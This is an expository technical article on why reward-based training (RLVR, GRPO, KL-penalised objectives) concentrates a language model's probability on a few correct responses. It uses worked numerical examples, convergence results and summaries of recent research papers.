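# Winner-takes-all dynamics in reward-based training of language models

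## How rewards on sampled responses change a language model

Winner-takes-all dynamics are the tendency of reward-based training to concentrate most of a language model's probability on one or a few responses, even when many others would earn the same reward. Researchers mostly study them in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a model answers a question several times, a program marks each answer right or wrong, and training makes the right answers more likely. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes RLVR as a standard approach to improving the reasoning of language models, especially in mathematics, where a program can reliably check a final answer.

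Many questions have more than one right answer, or more than one way to reach an answer. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of such questions. One requires an arithmetic expression that equals 18 and uses each of 3, 6 and 9 once. Both 3 + 6 + 9 and 6 × 9 ÷ 3 work, and a reward for correctness alone scores them equally.

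### From logits to the probability of a response

A language model writes a response one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. At each step the network takes the question and the response so far as input and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. This unnormalised score is the logit, z. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

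π(i) = exp(z_i) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_V)]

where V is the size of the vocabulary. Suppose that at the start of the puzzle only the tokens "3", "6" and "9" have any real chance, with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Adding the same number to all three logits would change nothing. Only differences count, and the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities is exactly the difference between their logits (here log(0.665/0.245) = 1). This log ratio is a convenient gauge of whether one option is gaining on another, because the probabilities of all the other options drop out of it.

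The model draws a token at random with these probabilities, appends it, and repeats until it draws an end marker. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) describes this process as a chain of decisions in which the state is the question plus everything written so far and the decision is the next token. The policy, π, is the rule that assigns probabilities to the decisions. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, including the end marker's. For example, if the model writes "3 + 6 + 9" with probabilities 0.665, 0.5, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 for the five tokens and 0.98 for the end marker, the response has probability 0.22.

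### What an update does to a sampled response

Training aims to raise the expected reward, the sum over all possible responses y of π(y) times the reward r(y). No computer can run through that sum, since the number of possible responses is astronomical. Policy-gradient methods get round this with an identity from calculus. The gradient of π(y) equals π(y) times the gradient of log π(y), so the gradient of the expected reward is

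Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y)

which is an average over responses drawn from the model itself. A program can therefore estimate it from samples: draw some responses, score them, and for each one move the network's weights in the direction that makes that response more likely, by an amount proportional to its score. Subtracting the same baseline from every score leaves the average unchanged and makes the estimate less noisy. What remains of the score after the subtraction is the advantage. A response with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and one with a negative advantage less likely.

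For a softmax, *Beyond the Sampled Token* (Peng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gives the gradient of the sampled token's log-probability as 1 − π for that token's own logit and −π for every other token's logit, where π is each token's own probability. (*Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) derives the corresponding gradient for the probability rather than its logarithm.) Suppose the model opened with "3", the response earned an advantage of +1, and the step size is 0.1. The logit of "3" rises by 0.1 × (1 − 0.665), about 0.034, while the logit of "6" falls by 0.024 and that of "9" by 0.009. The new probabilities are 0.677, 0.235 and 0.088. The update lowers the logit of every token the model did not draw, including any that would also have led to a right answer. If the model had opened with "9" instead, the logit of "9" would have risen by 0.091. An unlikely token therefore gets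 a larger increase each time it is drawn, but the model draws it less often.

A real network computes its logits by multiplying the last layer's output by a matrix of weights. All tokens in all responses share these weights, so updates interfere with each other. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) tracked the tokens of positively scored responses through a training step. Of those that already had a probability above 0.75, slightly fewer than half became more likely. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026) compared positively and negatively scored responses and found that the proportions of tokens that became more and less likely were very similar in both. The rule that a good score raises probability and a bad one lowers it is exact for a single sample whose logits can be adjusted independently, but it holds only loosely for individual tokens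 in a network.

Much of the theory ignores individual tokens for this reason. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, treat each complete outcome as one option with one logit, and study a model that picks a single option and receives its reward. This removes the problems of assigning credit to individual tokens and finding good responses, so any failure that remains must come from the objective or the update rule. Experiments are needed to test whether the same failure occurs in neural networks.

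### GRPO, step by step

The training method behind most of this literature is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict how well a response will do and takes the prediction as the baseline. GRPO does without the second network and compares several responses to the same question with one another:

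1. Sample G responses to one prompt from the current model. These are the group.
2. Score each response. In RLVR the reward is 1 if the response contains the correct final answer and 0 if it does not.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward from each reward.
4. Divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result is the advantage, A = (r − mean) / std, and every token of a response receives the advantage of the whole.
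5. Update the weights so that tokens with positive A become more likely and tokens with negative A less likely, within limits that a clipped importance ratio sets.

The importance ratio is a token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced the samples. For each token, the program maximises the smaller of ratio × A and the same product with the ratio clipped to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the ratio equals 1 at the first gradient step on a batch and moves away from 1 only if later steps reuse the same samples. Clipping limits this drift by setting a positively scored token's gradient to zero once its ratio exceeds 1 + ε, and a negatively scored token's gradient to zero once its ratio falls below 1 − ε. With ε = 0.2, a positively scored token that started at a probability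 of 0.30 has zero gradient once its probability passes 0.36.

*DeepSeekMath*'s own run sampled 64 responses per question and made a single update on each batch, so the ratio was 1 and clipping had no effect. d'Aliberti and colleagues also used each sample only once, so clipping can hardly explain the narrowing they measured in their trained models.

GRPO's original objective also included a KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. A learned reward model becomes unreliable when responses drift too far from those it was trained on, and the penalty limits this drift. A program that checks answers doesn't have this problem, so *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* drops the penalty. Many reasoning implementations now switch it off.

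The same paper argues against two divisions in GRPO. The first divides by the response's length, so each token in a short response gets a larger push than each token in a long one, upward if the response is correct and downward if it is wrong. The second divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always or nearly never solves. Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right") removes both and keeps the plain difference between a response's reward and the group's mean.

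### A group of eight

Suppose a model answers the puzzle eight times. Three responses add the numbers (method a), one computes 6 × 9 ÷ 3 (method b), and four are wrong, such as 9 × 3 − 6 = 21. The four correct responses get a reward of 1 and the four wrong ones get 0, so the mean is 0.5. Every reward is 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. The advantage is +1 for each correct response and −1 for each wrong one. Under Dr. GRPO, the advantages are +0.5 and −0.5.

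A related method, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), compares each response only with the others, so a response does not contribute to its own baseline. For a correct response in this group, the other seven include three correct ones, so its advantage is 1 − 3/7, or about 0.57. This is 8/7 of the Dr. GRPO value, and the advantages of the wrong responses change by the same factor. Using RLOO's baseline therefore rescales the update without changing how it treats one response relative to another.

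All four correct responses receive the same +1, with no bonus for the one that uses the less common method b and no penalty for the three that repeat method a. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) stress in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that when rewards only distinguish right from wrong, GRPO gives every correct response in a group the same advantage and every incorrect response another.

If all eight responses had been right, or all eight wrong, every reward would have equalled the mean and every advantage would have been zero. Xia and colleagues give the chance that a group contains both right and wrong responses as 1 − P^G − (1 − P)^G, where P is the probability that a single response is correct and G is the number of responses in the group. For groups of eight, this chance is 0.99 at P = 0.5 but only 0.15 at P = 0.02 or P = 0.98. When the model almost always or almost never answers a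 question correctly, most groups therefore produce no update.

### The success rate and the shares

P is the success rate for the prompt, the total probability that the policy gives to correct responses. Describing how that probability is divided among solutions requires a rule for which responses count as the same solution. d'Aliberti and colleagues use a checking program that returns either a failure or the solution mode to which the response belongs. In their arithmetic puzzles, 6 + 3 + 9 and 3 + 6 + 9 are the same mode because only the order differs. In their programming tasks, two programs belong to the same mode if they return the same outputs on the test inputs. Under these definitions, an arithmetic puzzle at the easiest level has between four and five catalogued modes on average, and a programming task has about 229. They repeated their analysis with coarser definitions and found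 that the programming results were more sensitive to the choice of definition than the results in the other domains.

The share q of a mode is its fraction of P, so a mode with share q has probability P × q. If the frequencies in the group of eight matched the model's probabilities exactly, P would be 0.5, with q(a) = 0.75 and q(b) = 0.25. Method a would then have probability 0.375 and method b 0.125.

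A second model that gives each method probability 0.25 also has a success rate of 0.5, as does a third that gives method a 0.499 and method b 0.001. All three have the same expected reward, and their accuracy carries no information about q. Lochab and colleagues prove the corresponding statement for a model that is always right. A policy that only ever gives one correct answer and a policy that spreads its probability evenly over all correct answers both reach the maximum expected reward, and the gradient is zero at both.

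### Measures of success and diversity

The most common measure beyond plain accuracy is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. For a prompt on which each response is correct with probability P, it is 1 − (1 − P)^k. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) adopted it from code generation and applied it to all tasks with verifiable rewards, to estimate what a model can solve at all rather than on a typical attempt.

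A second measure is the expected number of distinct solutions in k samples. A mode with share q appears at least once with probability 1 − (1 − Pq)^k, and summing this probability over all modes gives the expected number. Peng and colleagues apply the same formula to the next token. For any fixed number of samples, the expected number of distinct tokens approaches 1 as the top token's probability approaches 1.

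Pairwise diversity, 1 − Σq², is the probability that two correct responses drawn independently belong to different modes. It is 0 when all correct responses belong to one mode and 1 − 1/m when m modes have equal shares. Ecologists call it the Gini–Simpson index. The related quantity 1/Σq² gives an effective number of modes, which equals m when the shares are equal. Entropy, −Σ q log q, is also 0 for a single mode and largest for equal shares.

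Three invented policies for the puzzle, with a and b as the only correct modes and natural logarithms for the entropy, give these values:

| Policy | P | q(a), q(b) | pass@4 | Expected distinct solutions in 4 samples | Pairwise diversity | Entropy of q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Even split | 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.94 | 1.37 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Frequencies of the group of eight | 0.50 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.94 | 1.26 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
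| More accurate, narrower | 0.95 | 0.85, 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.46 | 0.26 | 0.42 |

Suppose training takes the model from the second row to the third. Pass@4 and the expected number of distinct solutions both rise, even though method a's share increases from 0.75 to 0.85. Method b also becomes slightly more likely in absolute terms (from 0.125 to 0.143), because the total probability of a correct answer nearly doubles and b receives a small part of the gain. The third policy also has a higher expected number of distinct solutions than the even split, because fewer of its four samples are wrong on average. For this reason, d'Aliberti and colleagues prefer pairwise diversity, which depends only on q.

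Another drawback is that estimating it requires at least two correct responses to the same prompt. The group of eight contains four, which form six pairs. Three pairs match (a with a) and three do not, so the estimate is 0.5, although the true value would be 0.375 if the shares were 0.75 and 0.25. The estimator is right on average but very noisy for one small group. Published figures average it over many prompts.

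Published pass@k results also need careful interpretation, because they are averages over many problems. If a model succeeds on two problems with probability 0.5 and 0.1, and training changes these to 1 and 0, average accuracy rises from 0.3 to 0.5 while pass@64 falls from 0.999 to 0.5. On a single prompt, pass@k depends only on P, so a fall in the average means that correct answers as a whole became rarer on some problems. Lochab and colleagues take the frequently reported combination of better pass@1 and worse pass@k as a sign that probability is concentrating on a small subset of the correct solutions, but the fall in pass@k is at best indirect evidence about q (a model that has dropped a method may fail on a problem where only that method works).

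The entropy of the next token can stay high while the final solutions narrow, since a model may vary its wording at every step and still arrive at the same answer. Different distributions can also have the same entropy. Two options with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 have an entropy of 0.69, and so do three options with probabilities of 0.773, 0.1135 and 0.1135, where one option clearly dominates. Peng and colleagues raise this objection to using entropy to guide training.

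### The question

In the group of eight, method a received three pushes of +1 and method b received one. If method a was three times as likely as method b to begin with, three times as many pushes might only keep the two in proportion, raising both at the expense of the wrong answers and leaving q unchanged. The objective does not favour concentration either, because an even split between the methods gets the same reward as an uneven one.

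Researchers disagree about why updates that reward every correct response equally end up favouring a few. Sinha and colleagues attribute this to the expected-reward objective itself, which weights each outcome's reward by the probability that the policy already gives it. Lochab and colleagues, like d'Aliberti and colleagues, say that the objective does not determine q, and that sampling and updating then settle it in favour of responses that are already common.

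## Competition between responses that earn different rewards

When one response earns more than another, a policy that always gives the best response has the highest possible expected reward, so training should end there. In RLVR the difference is usually between right and wrong responses, but finer differences appear when a task gives partial credit, a learned model does the scoring, or the checking program makes mistakes. The update rule determines how fast a better response catches up with a more common one, and whether it gains ground at all early in training.

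### Two update rules for one objective

The setting is a single prompt with a fixed list of possible responses, each with its own logit. Response i has probability π_i, reward r_i and advantage a_i = r_i − r̄, where r̄ = Σ π_i r_i is the policy's mean reward. The baseline r̄ is the policy's true mean reward instead of the mean of a sampled group, so there is no sampling noise.

Raising the logit z_i by a small amount δ raises π_i by π_i(1 − π_i)δ and lowers every other probability π_j by π_i π_j δ. Weighting these changes by the rewards and adding them up gives the effect on the mean reward:

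∂r̄/∂z_i = π_i (r_i − r̄) = π_i a_i

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, take this gradient as their update. Ordinary gradient ascent moves each logit at the rate π_i a_i. Since a log ratio is a difference between two logits,

d/dt log(π_i/π_j) = π_i a_i − π_j a_j (ordinary gradient)

where t is the number of steps times the step size. The factor π_i has a simple origin. The model has to draw a response before training can reinforce it, so between two responses with the same advantage, the one with twice the probability gets twice as many pushes.

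Natural gradient ascent measures the size of a step differently. The ordinary gradient gives the largest gain in reward for a given movement of the logits, while the natural gradient gives the largest gain for a given change in the distribution itself. The measure of that change is the KL divergence, KL(q‖p) = Σ q log(q/p), which is zero when the distributions q and p are identical and grows as they separate. Moving the logit of a rare response hardly changes the distribution, so the natural gradient moves it further. With independent logits this correction exactly cancels the factor π_i. Each logit then moves at the rate a_i, and the probabilities follow

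dπ_i/dt = π_i (r_i − r̄)

This is the replicator equation. In evolutionary biology it describes how types in a population grow or shrink according to whether their fitness is above or below the average. The mean reward drops out of the log ratio:

d/dt log(π_i/π_j) = r_i − r_j (replicator)

The ratio of the better response's probability to the worse one's grows exponentially at a constant rate, however rare the better response is. The solution of the replicator equation is π_i(t) ∝ π_i(0) exp(r_i t), where ∝ means "proportional to". A discrete version of the rule multiplies each probability by exp(η r_i), for a small step size η, then rescales the results to sum to 1. *Manifold Trajectories in Next-Token Prediction* (Lee-Jenkins, 2025) derives the replicator equation from this discrete rule, with token scores in place of rewards. For small η, the multiplier is about 1 + η r_i and the rescaling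 divides by about 1 + η r̄, so each probability changes by about η π_i (r_i − r̄).

GRPO doesn't make this correction, so with independent logits its average update keeps the factor π_i. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) compare GRPO to natural selection and call its dynamics replicator-style, but the equation they derive contains the softmax factor twice, once because the model samples responses in proportion to their probability, and again because a given change in a logit moves a common response's probability more than a rare one's. Their equation takes the replicator form only if "fitness" means π_i a_i, which depends on how common a response already is.

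The same paper sets the two flows side by side and labels the replicator flow "GRPO with KL regularization". In that derivation the KL term limits how far each step may go from the current policy. It isn't the penalty in GRPO's objective, which ties the policy to a fixed reference model. A paper that describes GRPO by the plain replicator equation, with rewards as fitness, is therefore idealising: it leaves out the extra reinforcement that a common response gets from being common. (The ordinary gradient law is an idealisation too, since a real network's logits are not independent.)

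### When the second-best response leads

Suppose three responses have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0 and starting probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The mean reward is 0.64.

| Response | Reward | Starting probability π | Advantage a | π × a |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best | 1 | 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.036 |
| Second-best | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.26 | 0.156 |
| Wrong | 0 | 0.3 | −0.64 | −0.192 |

The natural gradient moves each logit at the rate in the fourth column. The best response's logit rises faster than the second-best's by 0.36 − 0.26 = 0.1 per unit of time. Its probability starts 6 times smaller, so the two become equal at t = 10 ln 6, or about 18. By t = 3.3, the wrong response's probability has already fallen to about 0.02, and the second-best's has reached its peak of about 0.80. After that, the best response, with reward 1, slowly displaces the second-best, with reward 0.9.

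The ordinary gradient moves each logit at the rate in the last column, and now the second-best response's logit rises faster than the best's, at 0.156 against 0.036. In a numerical solution of the equation, the best response falls from one sixth as likely as the second-best to about one seventeenth as likely. Its probability drops from 0.10 to about 0.054 while the mean reward climbs steadily from 0.64 to 0.89, so the reward curve would not reveal the decline. The trend reverses only when the wrong response has almost disappeared. The mean reward is then close to 0.9, which leaves the second-best response with almost no advantage, while the best still has an advantage of about 0.1. The two become equally likely at around t = 230.

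The two times aren't strictly comparable, because a larger step size would speed up either rule. But following the same path faster wouldn't remove the detour.

### What exact gradients guarantee

The best response does win in the end. Mei and colleagues built on an earlier proof that softmax policy gradient converges, and showed how fast. With exact gradients, rewards between 0 and 1 and a step size of 0.4, the shortfall in expected reward after t steps is at most

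1 / (c² t)

where c is the lowest probability that the best response has at any point in the run. (If several responses tie for best, the argument uses their total probability.) They also proved a lower bound. For large t the shortfall is at least Δ²/(6t), where Δ is the reward gap between the best and second-best responses, so no step size up to 1 can beat a rate of 1/t. Under the replicator equation the shortfall eventually shrinks exponentially, like exp(−Δt).

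The constant c can make the upper bound almost useless. If the best response falls to a probability of 0.01, the bound is 10,000/t, which is uninformative for the first 10,000 steps. To show that such delays happen, Mei and colleagues ran the update on three responses with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Starting from probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy was close to optimal after 100 steps. They then swapped the first two probabilities, so that the best response started at 0.01 and the second-best at 0.05. The policy first moved toward the second-best response and took more than 7,000 steps to move away from it. A natural-gradient update with the same step size would have put the best response ahead after about 40 steps.

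They also showed that, for three responses with rewards r_1 > r_2 > r_3, once the ratio of the best response's probability to the worst's reaches (r_2 − r_3) / [2(r_1 − r_2)], the best response's probability can only rise. For rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, this ratio is 4. If the second reward were 0.99, it would be about 45. Gradient ascent therefore has more difficulty when the top two rewards are nearly equal, though settling on the second-best response then loses little reward.

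The policy can be almost stationary even when its shortfall is large. If the rewards are 5, 4 and 4 and the best response has probability 2ε, the shortfall is nearly 1, but the length of the gradient is at most 3ε. A flat reward curve is therefore poor evidence that training has found the best response. Problems with several successive decisions can be much worse. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* describes constructions in which softmax policy gradient needs exponentially many steps, or more, to make substantial progress, and it gives the same reason, that the optimal action's probability has come close to zero. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) surveys such worst cases, which should not be taken as typical of language models.

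All these guarantees assume exact gradients, in which a response with probability 0.01 contributes to every step. A group of eight sampled responses would not include it 92% of the time.

Experiments can test whether a language model behaves anything like a table of logits. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) made the comparison easy by fine-tuning Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters, each with a probability of about one half. "Alice" answered correctly when the question carried the label A and refused when it carried the label B. "Bob" did the reverse. The model named its character in each response, so the researchers could track which one was winning.

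They then ran reinforcement learning only on questions with label A, rewarding correct answers but not the choice of name. Averaged over five runs, the probability of Alice rose to nearly 1. Accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on label A and fell from 0.40 to 0 on label B, although the underlying questions were identical. These accuracies were measured by always taking the model's most likely token. In preliminary runs that sampled from the model's probabilities instead, accuracy on label A doubled from 0.30 to 0.60, as expected if training had changed how often Alice answered but not her ability. The same pattern appeared in models from two other families and in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma.

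So selection by reward also occurs in a network, at least in one that researchers have prepared for it. The experiment doesn't test the delay, because the two characters started equal and one of them earned almost no reward.

### Right against wrong, with a verifier that makes mistakes

Rad and colleagues treat the contest between right and wrong responses as one choice with a single logit, and follow the success rate P. The average update to the logit is P(1 − P) times the difference between the mean advantages of right and wrong responses, and a change in the logit changes P by a further factor of P(1 − P). GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is √(P(1 − P)) when the verifier is perfect, so the difference in advantages is 1/√(P(1 − P)). The law for a large group is then

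dP/dt = η [P(1 − P)]^(3/2)

where t now counts steps and η is the step size. Progress is fastest at P = 0.5. At P = 0.01 it is about 127 times slower, and at P = 0 it stops, since the model never produces anything to reinforce.

Now let the verifier make mistakes. It accepts a right response with probability TPR (the true positive rate) and a wrong one with probability FPR (the false positive rate). Everything turns on the difference, J = TPR − FPR, which statisticians call Youden's index. A perfect verifier has J = 1, and one that ignores the response has J = 0. If s = FPR + J × P is the overall chance that a response gets the reward, the law becomes

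dP/dt = η J [P(1 − P)]² / √(s(1 − s))

When J is positive, training raises P toward 1 however noisy the verifier is. When J is zero, P has no tendency to move, and when J is negative, training lowers P toward 0. Rad and colleagues summarise the positive case as "rate, not fate", meaning that errors slow learning but don't change where it ends.

They tested the prediction by training Qwen-2.5-3B, an open model, with GRPO on Python programming tasks and adding synthetic errors to the rewards. Over two passes through the data, accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, which is good evidence for the boundary at J = 0. The equation also predicts that noisy and clean training finish at the same accuracy, but two passes are too few to show this.

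How much an imperfect verifier slows training depends on the share of right responses, P. Rad and colleagues estimate that J = 0.5 requires roughly twice as many steps. For a verifier that accepts 75% of right responses and 25% of wrong ones, their equation gives half the speed of a perfect verifier at P = 0.5, but only about one sixth at P = 0.98. When nearly every response is right, a perfect verifier's rewards hardly vary, so dividing by their standard deviation magnifies the few differences that remain. If the verifier rejects some right responses, the standard deviation stays high, and the error rate falls like 1/t instead of the 1/t² seen with perfect rewards.

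A bigger limitation is that the law assumes that every wrong response is equally likely to be accepted. Suppose a test suite has a gap, so that one particular wrong program always passes, while right programs pass 80% of the time (perhaps because some run out of time). The wrong program's expected reward is 1 and a right program's is 0.8. If the wrong program is rare at first, J is close to 0.8 and the two-class law predicts success. But because the wrong program has the highest expected reward, training with exact gradients converges to it. As it spreads, the false positive rate climbs toward 1 and J falls toward −0.2. A high J at the start of training therefore doesn't guarantee success when the verifier consistently accepts particular wrong responses. Rad and colleagues note that error rates may drift as the policy changes, and that their equation gives only the direction of learning at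 each moment.

### What a KL penalty changes

Without a penalty, a reward gap of any size ends in total victory for the better response. A KL penalty changes the destination. The objective becomes the mean reward minus β × KL(π‖π_ref), where π_ref is the reference model and β is the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative with respect to each probability to zero, with the constraint that they add up to 1, gives the optimum:

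π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

At the optimum, the log ratio of two responses' probabilities equals their log ratio under the reference model plus the reward gap divided by β. When β is 0.1, a reward gap of 0.1 therefore multiplies the higher-reward response's probability relative to the other by e, about 2.7. The factor is e^10, about 22,000, when β is 0.01, and e^100, more than 10^43, when β is 0.001. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes a β of 0.001 as common.

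This formula is the replicator solution with 1/β in place of t. A policy that starts at the reference model and follows the replicator equation therefore passes through the penalised optimum for every β on its way to the best response, and it reaches the optima for weaker penalties later. In the three-response example, with the starting probabilities as the reference, the best two responses are equally likely at β = 1/(10 ln 6), about 0.056. With a stronger penalty, the second-best response stays more likely than the best one however long training lasts.

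This is central to GX-Chen and colleagues' argument. Maximising the penalised objective is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from the policy to π*, so even a perfect optimiser with unlimited computing power would end at π*. If π* puts nearly everything on one response, the narrowing comes from the objective, and better optimisation can't prevent it. They checked the formula on small problems with policies that could represent any distribution. With equal reference probabilities and a weak penalty, the trained policy collapsed onto the action with the highest reward. A strong penalty gave better coverage of the good actions but left more probability on bad ones. In another test, one good region had a reward of 0.75 and a peak reference probability of about 0.017, while the other had a reward of 1.0 but a peak reference probability of about 0.003. The formula predicts that the preference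 between them flips at β = 0.132, and in the trained policies it flipped between 0.15 and 0.10.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum and concludes that KL regularisation prevents mode collapse, because every response with nonzero probability under the reference model keeps a nonzero probability at the optimum. Both conclusions follow from the formula, but no one will ever sample a response with a probability of 10^−43, so GX-Chen and colleagues' definition of collapse is better for practical purposes. Sinha and colleagues similarly see the penalty as opposing the pressure toward collapse without removing it.

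The most contested part of the argument concerns the direction of the divergence. KL(π‖π_ref), the usual penalty, is the reverse KL. It charges the policy for producing responses that the reference model finds unlikely. The forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), charges it for neglecting responses that the reference model finds likely. Practitioners often call the reverse form "mode-seeking" and the forward form "mass-covering", and hope that switching to the forward form will preserve diversity. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that these descriptions come from problems where the model is too simple to match its target, such as fitting one bell curve to a distribution with two peaks. A flexible model can match the target under either divergence, and what matters then is the target. For the forward penalty the optimum is

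π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. They prove further that the gradient of this objective is in general not the gradient of a forward KL toward any fixed target, so the mass-covering intuition has no guarantee behind it.

Applying both formulas to the three-response example, with the same reference probabilities, gives the following optima (best, second-best and wrong response in that order):

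| β | Reverse KL penalty | Forward KL penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.133, 0.721, 0.147 | 0.132, 0.698, 0.170 |
| 0.1 | 0.312, 0.688, 0.000 | 0.475, 0.496, 0.029 |
| 0.01 | 0.9997, 0.0003, 0.0000 | 0.938, 0.059, 0.003 |

As GX-Chen and colleagues say, the best response takes over under both penalties as β shrinks. This happens much faster under the reverse penalty, where a lower-reward response's probability shrinks exponentially in 1/β, than under the forward penalty, where it shrinks roughly in proportion to β. At β = 0.01, the second-best response keeps about 200 times as much probability under the forward penalty as under the reverse. The 2025 paper says coverage depends primarily on the strength of the penalty and on the rewards and reference probabilities, "rather than the type of KL". The published version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed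 to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), is more careful and includes the type of penalty among the factors that jointly define the target.

Other researchers still think the direction matters in practice. *ARMOR* (2026) argues that the small penalties normally used fail because the reverse KL is mode-seeking, and Li et al. (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, call the choice a neglected key to diversity. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found in an ablation on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that the reverse form worked better for mathematics, and suggested that the forward form had kept entropy too high. This fits the table, where the forward penalty also leaves more probability on the wrong response.

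When two responses earn the same reward, the β term drops out of the log ratio, so the optimal policy keeps their probabilities in the same ratio as the reference model. This holds for both directions of the KL and for every positive β. In a toy experiment with equal rewards, GX-Chen and colleagues confirmed that the trained policy never came to favour the response that was less likely under the reference model. They also count keeping a very uneven ratio as collapse, because they judge collapse by whether all good responses end up with high probability.

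Measured by shares, though, such an optimum hasn't narrowed at all. If the reference model uses method a three times as often as method b on the arithmetic puzzle, so does π*, and q stays at 0.75 and 0.25. The penalty determines how P is divided among the correct solutions, which expected reward leaves open, but it enforces that division only weakly when β is small. At β = 0.001, a method that has doubled its probability relative to the reference incurs a penalty of 0.001 × ln 2, or about 0.0007, against a reward of 1 for being correct. If a trained model's correct solutions are more concentrated than its reference model's, the concentration must have arisen during the updates, because this optimum keeps the reference model's shares.

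## Why one of several equally good responses pulls ahead

Under the replicator equation, if two responses have the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities stays constant throughout training. But under ordinary gradient ascent, when their advantages are equal and positive, the ratio shifts further in favor of the more common response.

Sinha and colleagues, Lochab and colleagues and d'Aliberti and colleagues all explain concentration among correct responses this way. Their argument has four steps:

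1. The expected reward depends only on the success rate P, so the objective never resists concentration.
2. The model samples common responses more often. A group of G responses contains G × π_a copies of response a on average.
3. All correct responses in a group have the same advantage, so every copy gives its logit the same push.
4. The more common response therefore gets more pushes, its log ratio over the others grows, and the next group contains even more copies of it.

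An update chosen only to raise P can still change the shares, although the first step seems to imply otherwise. Raising the logit of a correct response a by a small amount δ raises P by π_a(1 − P)δ, which is larger for a common response than for a rare one. The steepest way to raise P in terms of logits therefore raises the logits of the most common correct responses most, even though all correct responses count equally in the objective.

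### One update, exactly

Suppose that every response has its own independent logit, and that training makes one update at the policy that produced the samples. A sampled response with advantage A moves its own logit by ηA(1 − π) and every other logit by −ηAπ, where η is the step size and π is the probability belonging to the logit that moves. Adding up the whole group gives, for response k,

Δz_k = η × [total advantage of the copies of k − π_k × total advantage of the group]

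The advantages in a group sum to zero, because they are differences from the group's own mean, so the second term vanishes. If A is now the advantage of a correct response and N_k the number of copies of k, a correct response's logit rises by ηAN_k. The log ratio of two correct responses a and b therefore changes by

Δ log(π_a/π_b) = η A (N_a − N_b)

This holds for any group size, and for GRPO, Dr. GRPO and RLOO alike, each with its own value of A.

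In the group of eight from the arithmetic puzzle, method a appears three times, method b appears once, and the advantage A of each correct answer is 1 under GRPO. With a step size of 0.1, the log ratio rises by 0.2. Method a goes from 3 to 3.66 times as likely as method b, so its share of the correct answers rises from 0.75 to 0.79. Method b still becomes more likely. If the wrong answers count as one response, b's probability rises from 0.125 to 0.141, because P rises from 0.50 to 0.66.

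If one method is already three times as common as another, giving it three pushes for every one the other gets widens its lead. Each push adds to a method's logit, which multiplies its probability relative to the other's, so the ratio would stay at 3 to 1 only if both methods got the same number of pushes.

Lochab and colleagues' comparison with Pólya's urn therefore understates the effect. In the classic urn, someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. If the urn holds three white balls and one black, and four draws produce three white and one black, it ends with six white and two black, still 3 to 1. Each colour's expected share stays constant, and every colour keeps a positive share in the long run. The softmax update multiplies probabilities instead of adding a fixed amount as the urn does, so a leading response gains share on average.

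How much it gains depends on the group's advantages as well as its counts. With the plain differences of Dr. GRPO, the average change in the log ratio per update is

η (G − 1)(1 − P)(π_a − π_b)

Apart from the constant G − 1, this is the ordinary gradient law with both advantages equal to 1 − P. Sinha and colleagues prove that law for exact gradients. Lochab and colleagues derive an average change of ηAG(π_a − π_b). They hold A constant and conclude that the ratio diverges faster and faster, but A shrinks toward zero as P approaches 1, so the acceleration can't last.

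The same formula applies to wrong responses, but A is negative, so a common wrong response gets more downward pushes than a rare one. The probabilities of wrong responses therefore become more equal, while those of correct responses become less equal.

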